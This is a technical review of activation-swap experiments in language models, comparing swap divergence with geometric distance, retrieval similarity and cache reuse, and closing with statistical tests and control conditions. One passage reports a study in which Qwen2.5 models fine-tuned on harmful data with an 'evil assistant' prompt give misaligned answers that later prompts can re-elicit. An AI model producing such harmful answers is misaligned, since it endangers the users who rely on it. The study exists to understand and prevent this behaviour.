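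One possible cause of the increase in divergence is the length of the vectors. In the two-number example, doubling both states leaves their cosine similarity at 0.98 but raises the divergence from 3.9 to 8.0 nats. States usually grow longer with depth, and models normally rescale them before the unembedding. The researchers describe only multiplying by the unembedding matrix. If they left out the rescaling, part of the increase comes from longer vectors rather than a clearer distinction between the senses. In the two larger models, some late-layer divergences were infinite, so the researchers compared ranks instead of values.

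### What the swaps add

The swaps avoid this problem because the model processes the inserted state through its remaining layers in the usual way. Besides overlap, Scott and colleagues report a "swap effectiveness", which their prose and their formula define differently. In the notation used here, the formula is

$$E(x\leftarrow y) = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^{C}_{x\leftarrow y}\,\|\,P_x\right)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^{C}_{x\leftarrow y}\,\|\,P_y\right)}$$

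In the formula, the numerator is how far the output has moved from the recipient's normal output, and the denominator is how far it still is from the donor's. The paper's prose instead gives the denominator as the divergence between the two normal outputs. Under that definition, a complete transfer would score about 1, but the late-layer values for homonyms ranged from 621 to 1,298, so the researchers evidently used the formula.

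The score grows without limit as the patched output approaches the donor's. A score of 800 means the remaining divergence from the donor's output is 1/800 of the divergence from the original output. If the swap moved the output by 3 nats, it ended up about 0.004 nats from the donor's. With a score of 1,200, it would be 0.0025 nats away, so the differences between models' scores in the late layers are almost no evidence of how strongly each model relies on the swapped state.

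The architecture would also produce high late-layer scores if Scott and colleagues read the prediction at the ambiguous word itself. The near-total transfer suggests that they did, since a last-layer swap there couldn't have changed a prediction at the end of the sentence. Middle-layer swaps are more informative because the later layers could still draw on the recipient's own context. These swaps still raised the overlap to between 0.66 and 0.79, so by the middle layers the state at the ambiguous word already carried most of what determined the next token.

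The choice of sentences limits how far this result generalizes. The swap experiments include only pairs whose predictions already differed clearly. "The car trunk" and "The tree trunk" did not meet this criterion for any model, and neither did "The small mouse" and "The wireless mouse". Many of the pairs that did meet it combine a noun with a verb, such as "Please read my book about science" and "Please help me book a flight". Nouns and verbs tend to be followed by different words for grammatical reasons alone, so a successful swap may transfer the part of speech along with the sense or instead of it. The study therefore shows that when two contexts already lead to different predictions, the state at the ambiguous word can carry that difference, but it doesn't measure how often a difference in meaning makes two states non-interchangeable.

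In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the activations of one layer at a time to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, this reduced the distance between senses in later layers by only 4% to 14%, but it removed 95% to 100% of the divergence between predictions. In the other two models, both measures fell sharply when the zeroed layer was an early one. The researchers found no architectural explanation for the difference between models. Zeroing a layer is a much cruder intervention than a swap, but the Llama result is another case in which the predictions changed greatly with little change in the geometry.

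### Distance as a ranking within one layer

The averages for ambiguous words show what happens from layer to layer. But to use distance as a substitute for swaps, an experimenter needs to know whether, within one layer, pairs with closer states also have more similar outputs.

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested this in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 short and 1,000 long passages from Wikipedia, all ending with a full stop. For every pair of passages, they measured the distance between the states at each layer and a symmetric KL divergence between the final predictions. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is high if the pairs with the most distant states also have the most different predictions.

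For the states at the full stop, the correlation was positive and increased gradually with depth, both for Euclidean distance and for the angle between the vectors, which contains the same information as cosine similarity. The full stop was the same token in every passage, so only the context varied.

The result was different four tokens from the end, where the passages had different words. The angle was unrelated to the predictions in the early layers and showed a clear positive correlation with them only in roughly the last third of the model. Euclidean distance had either no correlation or a negative one. When the researchers shuffled the words in the passages, they found no consistent relation between the angle and the predictions either.

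The two distances can differ this much because Euclidean distance also depends on the lengths of the vectors:

$$\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{a}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{b}\|^2 - 2\,\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|\cos\theta$$

Haim and McNamee infer that a state's length varies with the token and its context in ways that have little to do with how similar the predictions are. At the last layer, multiplying a state by a positive number makes the prediction more or less confident but does not change how the tokens rank by probability.

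The increasing correlation at the full stop is compatible with the ambiguous-word study, where distances fell in the late layers while predictions diverged. The correlation depends on the order of the pairs, while the ambiguous-word result concerns their average distance. Suppose that three pairs have distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in a middle layer and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in a late one. The average has fallen, but the pairs may also have changed order, so that the late distances rank them by the difference in their predictions better than the middle ones did. A late-layer distance can therefore help find the closest of several candidates even if no single threshold works at every layer.

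The correlations compare states with normal outputs rather than with the outputs after swaps. At the last position after the last layer, the two comparisons are the same. Earlier in the model, they can differ because the output also depends on the states at other positions.

Haim and McNamee therefore added interventions, using 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from January is". They shifted states by the difference between two average states, such as those for prompts that lead to "March" and prompts that lead to "May". Shifting the state of an input word, such as the starting month, worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while shifting the state of the final token towards a different answer worked mainly in the last third.

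Changing only the direction of the final token's state, while keeping its length, still worked in the late layers. Changing only the length had almost no effect at any layer. For input words, changing only the direction was largely ineffective even in the early layers, where the original shift had worked. The original shift added a difference to the state and kept everything else, whereas the directional version replaced the whole direction with an average and so erased other information about the prompt. The weak result for input words therefore does not necessarily mean that direction is unimportant in the early layers.

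### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Swaps compare two endpoints and say nothing about the states between them. In 2024, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) examined those intermediate states in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the states $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer, and inserted mixtures of them into the run on the first prompt:

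$$h(\alpha) = A + \alpha\,(B - A)$$

They increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 over 50 evenly spaced values. At each one, they measured how far the state after the last layer had moved from its normal value, as a fraction of the distance it moved when $\alpha$ was 1.

Janiak and colleagues moved an activation in Qwen2-0.5B from its value for "The house at the end of the street was very" to its value for "The house at the end of the street was in". The output stayed almost the same at first, changed abruptly, and then stayed almost the same again. When they did this for "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence with "dust" in place of "mist", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, in which small movements have little effect, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions.

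If this is correct, whether a boundary lies between two states matters more than the distance between them. Two states far apart in one region can be nearly interchangeable, unlike two close states on opposite sides of a boundary. The researchers measured the output before the unembedding, so the flat stretches are not simply a result of softmax changing little when the model is already confident.

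Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical curve was steeper in larger models and became steeper as training progressed, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The models therefore learn the boundaries during training. The results were similar in several other model families but not in Gemma.

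The evidence for a connection with meaning is weaker. It comes from three similar and three dissimilar pairs, and one of the pairs the researchers called dissimilar was "And then she picked up the phone to call her" and the same sentence ending in "him". The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, but the most likely next token is "mom" after one and a full stop after the other. In this case, the jump matches the difference in prediction better than the difference in meaning. Because every curve is scaled to end at 1, the curves also don't show how large the change was. The straight line for "mist" and "dust" shows that the change was gradual, but it could still have been large. The researchers also found less difference between similar and dissimilar pairs in larger Qwen2 models.

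A later approach measures sensitivity at a single point instead of along a path. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, use the Fisher information matrix $F(h)$, which describes how quickly the output distribution changes as the state $h$ moves in each direction. For a small movement $\delta$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid h+\delta)\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F(h)\,\delta$$

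In the two-number example, $F$ is zero in the direction of $c$, because changing $c$ doesn't affect the prediction. It is $16\,p(1-p)$ in the direction of $d$, where $p$ is the probability of the first token. When $d$ is 0, the tokens are equally likely and $F$ is 4, so moving $d$ by 0.1 changes the output by about 0.02 nats. When $d$ is 1, the first token has a probability of 98%, and the same movement changes the output by only 0.0014 nats.

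Movements of the same size and direction can thus have effects that differ by a factor of fourteen when made at two different points, and the effects can differ by much more between directions. Tanvir and Zhong report the same general pattern in real models, where movements of similar Euclidean length led to substantially different changes in the prediction.

The local approximation does not replace a swap, because donor and recipient are usually far apart. Moving from $d = 1$ to $d = -1$ changes the output by 3.9 nats, but the Fisher matrix at $d = 1$ predicts only 0.57 nats. The matrix measures only how sensitive the output is near the recipient, so it misses the steeper change between recipient and donor.

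### Paraphrases, changed meanings and unrelated inputs

If a model treats two inputs alike because they have the same meaning, a paraphrase should be a better donor than a sentence with a different meaning. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) tested this in *Invariant Features in Language Models* with nine models of 4 to 16 billion parameters. They generated 1,400 groups of sentences, each built around one original. For "What is the official language of France?", the variants include:

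- a paraphrase, "Which language holds official status in France?"
- a question on the same topic with a different meaning, "What is the national currency of France?"
- a question on another topic, "What is the longest river in South America?"

Each group has 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a changed meaning, half of which keep the topic. The researchers did not swap whole states. They first looked for directions in which the final token's state changes a lot when the meaning changes but little when only the wording does. For a direction $v$, they calculated

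$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^{\top}S_{\text{changed}}\,v}{v^{\top}S_{\text{paraphrase}}\,v}$$

The numerator is the average squared movement along $v$ from the original to sentences with a changed meaning, and the denominator is the average squared movement to paraphrases. If these are 4 and 0.1, the ratio is 40. The directions with the highest ratios form what the researchers call the invariant subspace. They used half of each group to find it and the other half to test it.

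They replaced the original's component in this subspace with the donor's and measured the KL divergence from the normal output to the new one. The averages were 0.034 to 0.052 for paraphrases, 0.337 to 0.427 for same-group donors with a changed meaning, and 0.974 to 0.986 for donors from other groups. Within each model, a changed meaning had about eight to ten times the effect of a paraphrase.

This order is what we would expect if the subspace carried meaning, but the method makes part of it likely in advance. It selects directions in which paraphrases differ little, so swapping between paraphrases along these directions hardly moves the state and will usually have a small effect. Testing on separate sentences shows that the subspace also works for new paraphrases of the same original, but it does not remove this advantage.

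When Dasgupta and colleagues swapped the part of the state outside the subspace in one model, paraphrases also changed the output noticeably. The effect increased with depth at about the same rate for paraphrases and for sentences with a changed meaning, with no consistent gap between them. Paraphrases were therefore interchangeable in the selected subspace but not in the state as a whole. The researchers suggest that the part outside the subspace holds a mixture of wording and leftover meaning.

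The model may need some of this remainder to predict its next token. The set of paraphrases includes questions rewritten as statements. A question about the official language of France calls for an answer, while a statement that already names French calls for a new sentence or further detail. The two mean much the same thing, but a good model should continue them differently. If a swap between them changes the output, that doesn't necessarily mean the model fails to represent their shared meaning. Swapping between two wordings of an instruction can also change the output if they imply different forms of answer.

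The divergences also measure only how much the output changed, not what it changed to. A donor about France's currency moved the prediction by about 0.4 nats, but we can't tell from this whether the model became more likely to answer "the euro". A transfer score would help to settle this.

Oddly, the averages for unrelated donors are within 0.012 nats of each other in nine models from different families, even though KL divergence has no upper limit and depends on how confident each model is. The averages for paraphrases vary by about half. So the ordering of the three kinds of donor is more trustworthy than the exact distances between them.

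Tanvir and Zhong replace the squared movements in $\lambda$ with Fisher information. Their method selects directions in which the prediction is sensitive around sentences with a changed meaning but insensitive around paraphrases. According to their summary of the results, its effects on predictions separated changes of meaning from changes of wording more clearly than the earlier method's did, and it generally found more reproducible subspaces. Part of this advantage is expected, because the method selects directions by their effect on predictions and the comparison scores them by similar effects. The method also chose systematically different directions from the earlier one, so the directions in which states move most when the meaning changes are not always the ones to which the output is most sensitive.

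Both methods compare sentences in the same language, which often share many words. A translation shares the meaning but few of the tokens, so it would be a stricter test of whether meaning or wording makes two inputs interchangeable. Dasgupta and colleagues leave multilingual inputs for future work.

Swapping activations between translations can also produce a large divergence without any difference in the facts. Suppose the recipient is "The Colosseum is in" and the donor is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", a pair that Heimersheim and Nanda suggest. The next word should be "Rome" in English and "Roma" in Italian, so swapping the whole final state could change the language of the output even if the model represents the Colosseum and its city in the same way for both. To test for a shared concept, an experimenter could add the probabilities of "Rome" and "Roma", or swap only the part of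 the state that carries the city. A control donor in Italian about another landmark would show whether the city had transferred along with the language.

### When meaning, distance and interchangeability agree

Very small distances do provide a guarantee. Consider a swap at the last position after the last layer, and leave out the rescaling. If $W$ is the length of the longest row of the unembedding matrix, no logit can change by more than $W$ times the distance between the two states. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term that depends on all the logits, and neither part can change by more than this amount. The swap divergence is an average of changes in log-probability, so

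$$D_C(x\leftarrow y) \le 2W\,\|h_x - h_y\|$$

In the two-number example, $W$ is about 2.24. States that are 0.01 apart can therefore diverge by at most 0.045 nats. For (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are 2 apart, the limit is 8.9 nats, which is above the actual divergence of 3.9 nats.

The guarantee requires Euclidean distance, since cosine similarity ignores vector length. It also works in only one direction, because two distant states can still have the same effect. At earlier layers the limit can be much looser, especially near a boundary between stable regions, where a small difference grows as it passes through the remaining layers.

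This fits Variengien's finding that grouping inputs by activation distance worked as well as grouping them by swaps only when the groups were small. Small groups can consist of near-duplicates, which distance identifies well, but large groups usually have to include inputs whose activations at that site differ in ways that don't affect the model's output. Only a swap or a measure of sensitivity can identify such inputs.

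Agreement between meaning and interchangeability depends more on the task. The two are most likely to agree when the sentences call for the same kind of continuation and the site carries the information that determines it. A request for France's official language and a close paraphrase of it meet the first condition, but a question and a statement of its answer do not.

Conversely, inputs with different meanings can have interchangeable states, which is easy to overlook because experimenters tend to exclude such cases. "The small mouse" and "The wireless mouse" describe an animal and a computer accessory, but a verb or a comma could follow either. If the model's next-token predictions for the two are nearly the same, swapping their states at "mouse" in the last layers will hardly change the next token. The difference in meaning may affect the output only a few words later, when the continuation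 could be "ran under the sofa" or "ran out of battery".

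## Swap measures compared with retrieval similarity

Search systems score stored texts against a query and return the highest-scoring ones. If those scores ranked pairs of inputs in roughly the same order as swap divergence, an experimenter could use them to guess which inputs a language model treats alike. No study appears to rank the same pairs by both measures. The closest work on search itself, *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025), uses activation patching to explain how a model judges relevance but does not compare two rankings. The other evidence comes from studies that compare retrieval scores with behaviour and from systems that reuse one prompt's internal states for another.

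### How retrieval ranks texts

Lexical retrieval compares words. The simplest score, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that occur in either. "What is the capital of France?" shares five of seven words with "What is the capital of Japan?", which gives 0.71. The France question shares three of nine words with its paraphrase "Which city is the French capital?", which gives 0.33. Jaccard similarity therefore ranks a question with a different answer above the paraphrase.

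TF-IDF gives more weight to rare words. If a collection has $N$ texts and $n_w$ of them contain the word $w$, the weight of $w$ in a text is

$$\text{count of } w \times \ln\frac{N}{n_w}$$

In a collection of 1,000 texts, TF-IDF gives a word that occurs in ten of them a weight of 4.6 per occurrence, and a word that occurs in all of them a weight of zero. The similarity of two texts is the cosine between their lists of weights. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) describes using both TF-IDF and embeddings to find similar story-writing prompts, and cautions that two prompts with similar meanings may set different tasks.

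Embedding retrieval uses a separate model to turn each text into a single vector. *KGCache* (Stanic, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors with 384 entries, scaled to length 1 so that the cosine of two vectors equals their dot product. It compares a new question with every stored one and accepts the one with the highest cosine if that cosine reaches a chosen threshold.

Which texts an embedding model places close together depends on how it was trained. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) notes that training on queries paired with passages produces a different similarity geometry from other training objectives. Such training places a question near the passage that answers it, for example "What is the capital of France?" near "Paris is the capital of France." But a question and a statement of its answer call for different continuations, so swapping their final-token states in a late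 layer would probably change the output greatly, even though a search for the question should return the statement.

### Relevant texts and interchangeable states

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a version of Pythia-410M that had learned facts about countries from statements. It could complete the statements but gave none of the tested answers when the prompt was a list. The researchers replaced the state at the end of the list prompt with one from a statement prompt and kept it there while the model generated text.

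In layers 1 to 5, the share of exact answers rose from zero to about 0.95 or 0.96 with a donor about the same fact, and to 0.93 to 0.96 with a donor about a different fact. At layer 6, the shares were 0.78 with the same-fact donor and 0.70 with the different-fact donor. In the earlier layers, the inserted state evidently affected how the model answered, while the list prompt supplied the country. The two donors were nearly interchangeable at this site, although a search system would have good reason to rank them differently. The layer 0 result, 0.95 with either donor, is uninformative because the swap there only replaces the prompt's last token.

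A pair of texts has one retrieval score but a separate swap divergence for each site. In the ambiguous-word experiments by Scott and colleagues, swaps in the early layers transferred little of the donor's prediction, while swaps in the late layers transferred nearly all of it. A retrieval score might rank pairs correctly at one layer, but one score can't reflect both levels of transfer.

In systems that store memories of past conversations, Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, separate a memory's chance of retrieval from its effect on the answer. For a memory $m$ and a question $q$, they write

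$$U(m\mid q) = P(m \text{ retrieved}\mid q) \times U_R(m\mid q)$$

The second factor is the change in expected answer quality when $m$ replaces the lowest-ranked memory in the prompt. This swaps text instead of activations. On two benchmarks, the retriever never selected 54% and 67% of the memories that the answers required. In Mem0, a memory system already in use, the median rank of the missed evidence was 139 out of 291 stored memories. A low retrieval score was therefore poor evidence that a text would not affect the output.

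### Similar prompts that need different answers

Semantic caches allow a more direct comparison between embedding similarity and outputs. They store a model's answers and reuse one when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one, which avoids running the model again. *MVR-cache* (2026) describes how such a cache can record each matched pair's similarity score and whether the two prompts' normal responses agree. These records measure output agreement rather than interchangeability.

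*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) summarises results from an earlier system, vCache, in which the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily and the best threshold varied widely. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) offers one reason: adding a constraint can change the required answer while barely changing the prompt's embedding.

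*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a test of GPTCache, an embedding-based cache, on shopping requests that had the same structure but named different items. Every answer that GPTCache reused was wrong, which was inevitable because no request was repeated. The test shows that embeddings can rate requests for different things as very similar, but not how often this causes errors in ordinary use.

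The mismatch does less damage if the cache supplies only background information. Stanic and colleagues reused facts retrieved for an earlier question but still had the model answer the new one. On one of their two question sets, the reused facts overlapped only partly with the normally retrieved ones at every threshold that produced a match. With thresholds of 0.90 for one set and 0.95 for the other, the F1 score, which measures answer quality, stayed within 1.2 percentage points of its normal value, so different contexts can lead to answers of similar quality.

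### Hidden states and text as predictors of behaviour

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) measures similarity without swaps. Training a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated questions. Inoculation prompting reduces this effect by including a prompt during training that requests the bad behaviour, then leaving that prompt out later. Some later prompts can still bring the behaviour back, which the researchers call re-elicitation.

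The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five harmful datasets with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." In the smaller model, the average rate of misaligned answers was 1.2% without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. They then tested 18 system prompts to see which kind of similarity best predicted how strongly each prompt brought back the misaligned behaviour.

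To compare hidden states, they measured the cosine similarity between the state at the last token before the response and the average state across the training examples. To compare text, they used BGE, an embedding model, to measure how similar each prompt was to the training prompt. They measured similarity and behaviour on different questions. A second experiment used 20 prompts and models that had learned to answer in capital letters. The table gives the average rank correlations between similarity and behaviour.

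| Behaviour | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Three lexical measures, including Jaccard similarity and TF-IDF, had positive but only moderate correlations with behaviour.

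The choice of prompts may explain the negative correlations. The training prompt in the second experiment was "You always capitalize your responses." The test set included "Do not write in uppercase" and "Use lowercase only", which are on the same topic but give the opposite instruction. It also included "Respond as a town crier calling news through the streets", which shares few words with the training prompt but may well produce capital letters. With only 20 prompts, a few such cases could reverse the sign of the correlation.

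The comparison also favours hidden states. Kwon and colleagues selected the layer with the highest correlation, whereas the embedding score had no comparable setting to tune. According to a figure caption, they measured the layer correlations on held-out prompts, but the paper lists only one set of prompts for each behaviour. For capital letters, the selected layers were close to the output, where the state before the response almost determines its first token. Similarity between these states therefore partly measures the output itself.

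Kwon and colleagues note that their results are correlational. To test whether the states produce the behaviour, an experimenter could copy the final-token state from a run with the training prompt into a run with a harmless prompt and the same question, then count the misaligned answers.

### Reusing keys and values between prompts

Some engineering systems perform a kind of swap. A language model normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. *SemShareKV* (Zhao and Mastorakis, 2025) reuses the cache from one prompt to process a similar prompt faster.

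The system finds a similar stored prompt and matches each new token to the most similar token in it, using token embeddings that include position. It then arranges the stored keys and values in the order of the new prompt. It recomputes the whole first layer, identifies the tokens whose stored states deviate most, and recomputes some tokens in the later layers. It also discards tokens that receive little attention. This is only a partial swap, because the model replaces some of the donor's states with newly computed ones.

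The measured losses were small. ROUGE-L scores an answer from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference answer. Across eight tasks and two models, scores changed by −1.1 to +2.4 points compared with normal processing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 32.5% in Mistral-7B and from 55.0% to 51.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. That is three and eight fewer correct answers out of 200.

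Zhao and Mastorakis also replaced the matched cache entries with zeros or random entries. The table gives ROUGE-L for Mistral-7B on summaries of dialogues and news.

| Source of the keys and values | Dialogues | News |
|---|---|---|
| Normal processing | 18.79 | 22.10 |
| Similar prompt | 21.22 | 23.15 |
| Zeros | 14.63 | 17.71 |
| Random entries | 5.38 | 12.67 |

The reused states contributed something useful. But in seven of the nine datasets, the rewritten texts had a ROUGE-L similarity of 78 to 92 with the originals, so many of the matched tokens were probably the same words. The scores also compare answers with a reference rather than with the model's normal output. Two different summaries can score equally well, so reuse may have changed the output even where the score stayed stable.

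Reuse is harder when prompts are worded differently. *RKSC* (2026) describes reusing keys and values when hidden states are similar enough. On reworded versions of 15 problems, this method achieved 28.6% reuse, while a cache that requires identical tokens could reuse nothing. That figure measures how often the method allowed reuse, not whether reuse changed the answers.

Overall accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when a model chose between candidate answers, reusing cached states could leave accuracy about the same but substantially change which candidate the model selected. Some changes appear only after the first token. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026), an updated version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the previous version's cache. On one question-answering task, the first token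 was the same as without reuse in 87.5% of cases, yet 46.2% of the answers changed later. In one case, the answer changed from "Washington, D.C." to "St. Louis".

In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found similar effects when they transferred caches between related models. Qwen3-8B answered 84.2% of 240 questions correctly with its own cache but 76.2% with the cache of its base version, even though the first generated tokens were identical. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 72.5% to 82.9% with the cache of Qwen3.6-27B. Zhou and colleagues conclude that similar states do not guarantee stable answers or a stable response to changes in the cache. These experiments used the same texts in different models, so the results do not estimate the loss from reusing states between similar prompts.

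Another experiment in the same paper compared cached states within individual models. Similarity between keys was good enough to match records about the same entity and attribute in 20 of 22 model variants. But distance between values could not identify which later records replaced an earlier one, for example by changing a duration from 12 hours to 18. Its AUCs were 0.454 to 0.493. An AUC is the probability of ranking a true case above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A trained classifier that used both keys and values reached 0.862 in Qwen3.8-27B, so the cache did contain information about replacement that simple distance between values missed.

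### Retrieval as a measure of the outcome

Retrieval can also score the result of an intervention, as Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, did in experiments on transferring states between models. Because different models can use different internal coordinates, a trained network first converted the source model's state on a question into the target model's coordinates. Each trial then had three steps:

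1. Insert the converted state at the last position of the prompt "Answer:", after a middle layer of the target model.
2. Let the target model write 25 tokens, then combine its states for that text into one vector.
3. Compare this vector with the target model's own vectors for 20 questions. The trial succeeds if the source question is the nearest.

Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Each model pair had 30 trials (ten questions with three random seeds each) and a control that inserted the state for a wrong question. The table also shows how often the converted state retrieved the right question before the target model wrote anything.

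| Models | Converted state | Text after real insertion | Text after wrong-question control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The converted states retrieved questions about equally well in all three pairs, but inserting them had a detectable effect on the text in only one. That positive result is fragile, with seven successes in 30 trials and a p-value of 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs.

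The statistical test treats the trials as independent, although each question was used in three trials. A test that counted each question once would give the same uncorrected p-value of 0.016 if the seven successes came from seven questions, but 0.25 if they came from only three.

Retrieval can succeed even when the model answers incorrectly. Given the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. Given the state for a question about the wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about the number of legs on animals. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore claims only that the inserted state influenced the output, not that its meaning transferred.

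The score can also miss real effects. A bare "81" would be the correct answer to the first question, but its vector might be nearer to another question about numbers. If an insertion moved the right question from tenth place to second, the trial would still count as a failure. The result also depends on which questions are in the pool. Topic alone may be enough to pick the right question from 20 on varied subjects, but not from 20 about arithmetic. For the two pairs with Mistral-7B, the KL divergence from the model's normal output would show whether the insertion had no effect or one that the score missed.

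### Comparing two tables of similarities

An experimenter could compare swap divergence with retrieval similarity by measuring both for every pair in one set of inputs. The swap table has two values for each pair, one for each direction, so the experimenter first has to combine them. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports a similar table for swaps between layers instead of inputs, covering 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2-Medium. Ranking the pairs by the average of the two values gave almost the same order as ranking them by the larger value, with a correlation above 0.99. Swaps between inputs can be much less symmetric, so trying both methods would be sensible.

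The next step is a rank correlation over one half of each table, leaving out the diagonal. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses this method to test whether attention heads have similar outputs for prompts that share a concept. For a small example, take these four inputs:

- A is "What is the capital of France?"
- B is "Which city is the French capital?"
- C is "What is the capital of Japan?"
- D is "Paris is the capital of France."

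The values below are invented, and rank 1 is the most similar pair.

| Pair | Embedding similarity | Rank | Swap divergence (nats) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A and D | 0.90 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| B and D | 0.85 | 3 | 2.7 | 5 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 4 | 0.9 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.70 | 5 | 1.0 | 3 |
| C and D | 0.60 | 6 | 3.0 | 6 |

With $m$ pairs and a rank difference of $d$ for each, Spearman's rank correlation is

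$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 16}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.54$$

The two measures agree on the paraphrase but disagree about whether the statement or the question about Japan is closer to A.

A correlation covers the whole ranking, but search systems usually need only the top results. The experimenter should therefore also compare nearest neighbours. Let $R_k(i)$ and $S_k(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ by retrieval and by swaps. For $n$ inputs, the average agreement is

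$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|R_k(i) \cap S_k(i)|}{k}$$

With $k = 1$, the agreement in the example is 100%, because under both measures A and B are each other's nearest neighbours and A is the nearest neighbour of C and D. With $k = 2$, it is 75%, but random choices would agree 67% of the time, since each input has only three possible neighbours. For $n$ inputs, the agreement expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$.

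Neighbour rankings are also less sensitive to a few very large activations. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the internal states of two models using neighbour agreement and CKA, a measure of similarity between sets of vectors. In the middle layers, neighbour agreement was 0.18 to 0.30 for trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for untrained ones. CKA was instead lower for trained models (0.01 to 0.02) than for untrained ones (0.81 to 0.82).

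Embedding similarity and swap divergence may agree only because both respond to shared words. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains after adjusting for word overlap $w$:

$$\rho_{rs\cdot w} = \frac{\rho_{rs} - \rho_{rw}\,\rho_{sw}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{rw}^2)(1-\rho_{sw}^2)}}$$

Here $r$ is retrieval similarity and $s$ is similarity measured by swaps. If $r$ and $s$ have a correlation of 0.5 and each has a correlation of 0.7 with word overlap, their correlation after adjusting for word overlap is only 0.02. The experimenter can adjust for differences in length in the same way, or for word overlap and length together with a regression on ranks.

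Testing whether the correlation could be due to chance is harder because the pairs are not independent. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs, and each input belongs to 99 of them, so one unusual input can shift 99 entries in each table. The usual 5% test assumes that the pairs are independent, and a correlation as small as 0.03 would pass it.

The solution is a Mantel test, which permutes the inputs instead of the pairs. The experimenter keeps one table fixed and shuffles the input labels of the other, so that each input's values move together. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as high as the real one.

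In the example, there are 24 ways to label the four inputs, and seven of them give a correlation of at least 0.54, so the p-value is 7/24, or 0.29. Permuting the six pairs as if they were independent would give 0.15.

The inputs should also be the units for a confidence interval, which can be computed by repeatedly resampling them and rebuilding both tables each time. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) similarly resamples prompts instead of model pairs when comparing models by KL divergence and by embeddings of their responses.

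The experimenter should choose the site for the swaps in advance or using separate inputs. If the choice uses the same data, the selection has to be repeated in each permutation. For example, an experimenter who tests 30 layers and reports the highest correlation should also take the highest of the 30 correlations in every permutation.

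## Control conditions and what each one rules out

A swap divergence of 0.45 nats could have at least two causes. The donor's state may differ from the recipient's in a way that matters for the prediction, such as its meaning. Or the swap may disturb the run whichever donor is used, because the remaining layers combine the donor's state with the recipient's states at other positions. To distinguish these causes, the experimenter has to compare the divergence with those from other interventions on the same recipient at the same site.

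Suppose we claim that a model treats inputs alike at a site when they share a property, such as meaning. The evidence would be that donors that share the property with the recipient ("similar donors") change the output less than donors that don't. The table lists controls for such a claim.

| Control | Rival explanation | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | The patching code itself changes the output | The divergence is clearly above zero |
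| Unrelated donor | The output barely depends on this site | Unrelated donors change the output as little as similar ones |
| Norm-matched random direction | The model tolerates any disturbance of this size | Random vectors change the output as little as similar donors |
| Shuffled donor (real donor states assigned to the wrong recipients) | The effect comes from something all the donors have in common, such as the prompt format | Shuffling makes no difference |
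| Same answer by a different computation | The inputs are alike only in their answers | These donors change the output as little as donors with the same computation |
| Same computation in different words | The model responds to wording | These donors change the output as much as donors with a different computation |
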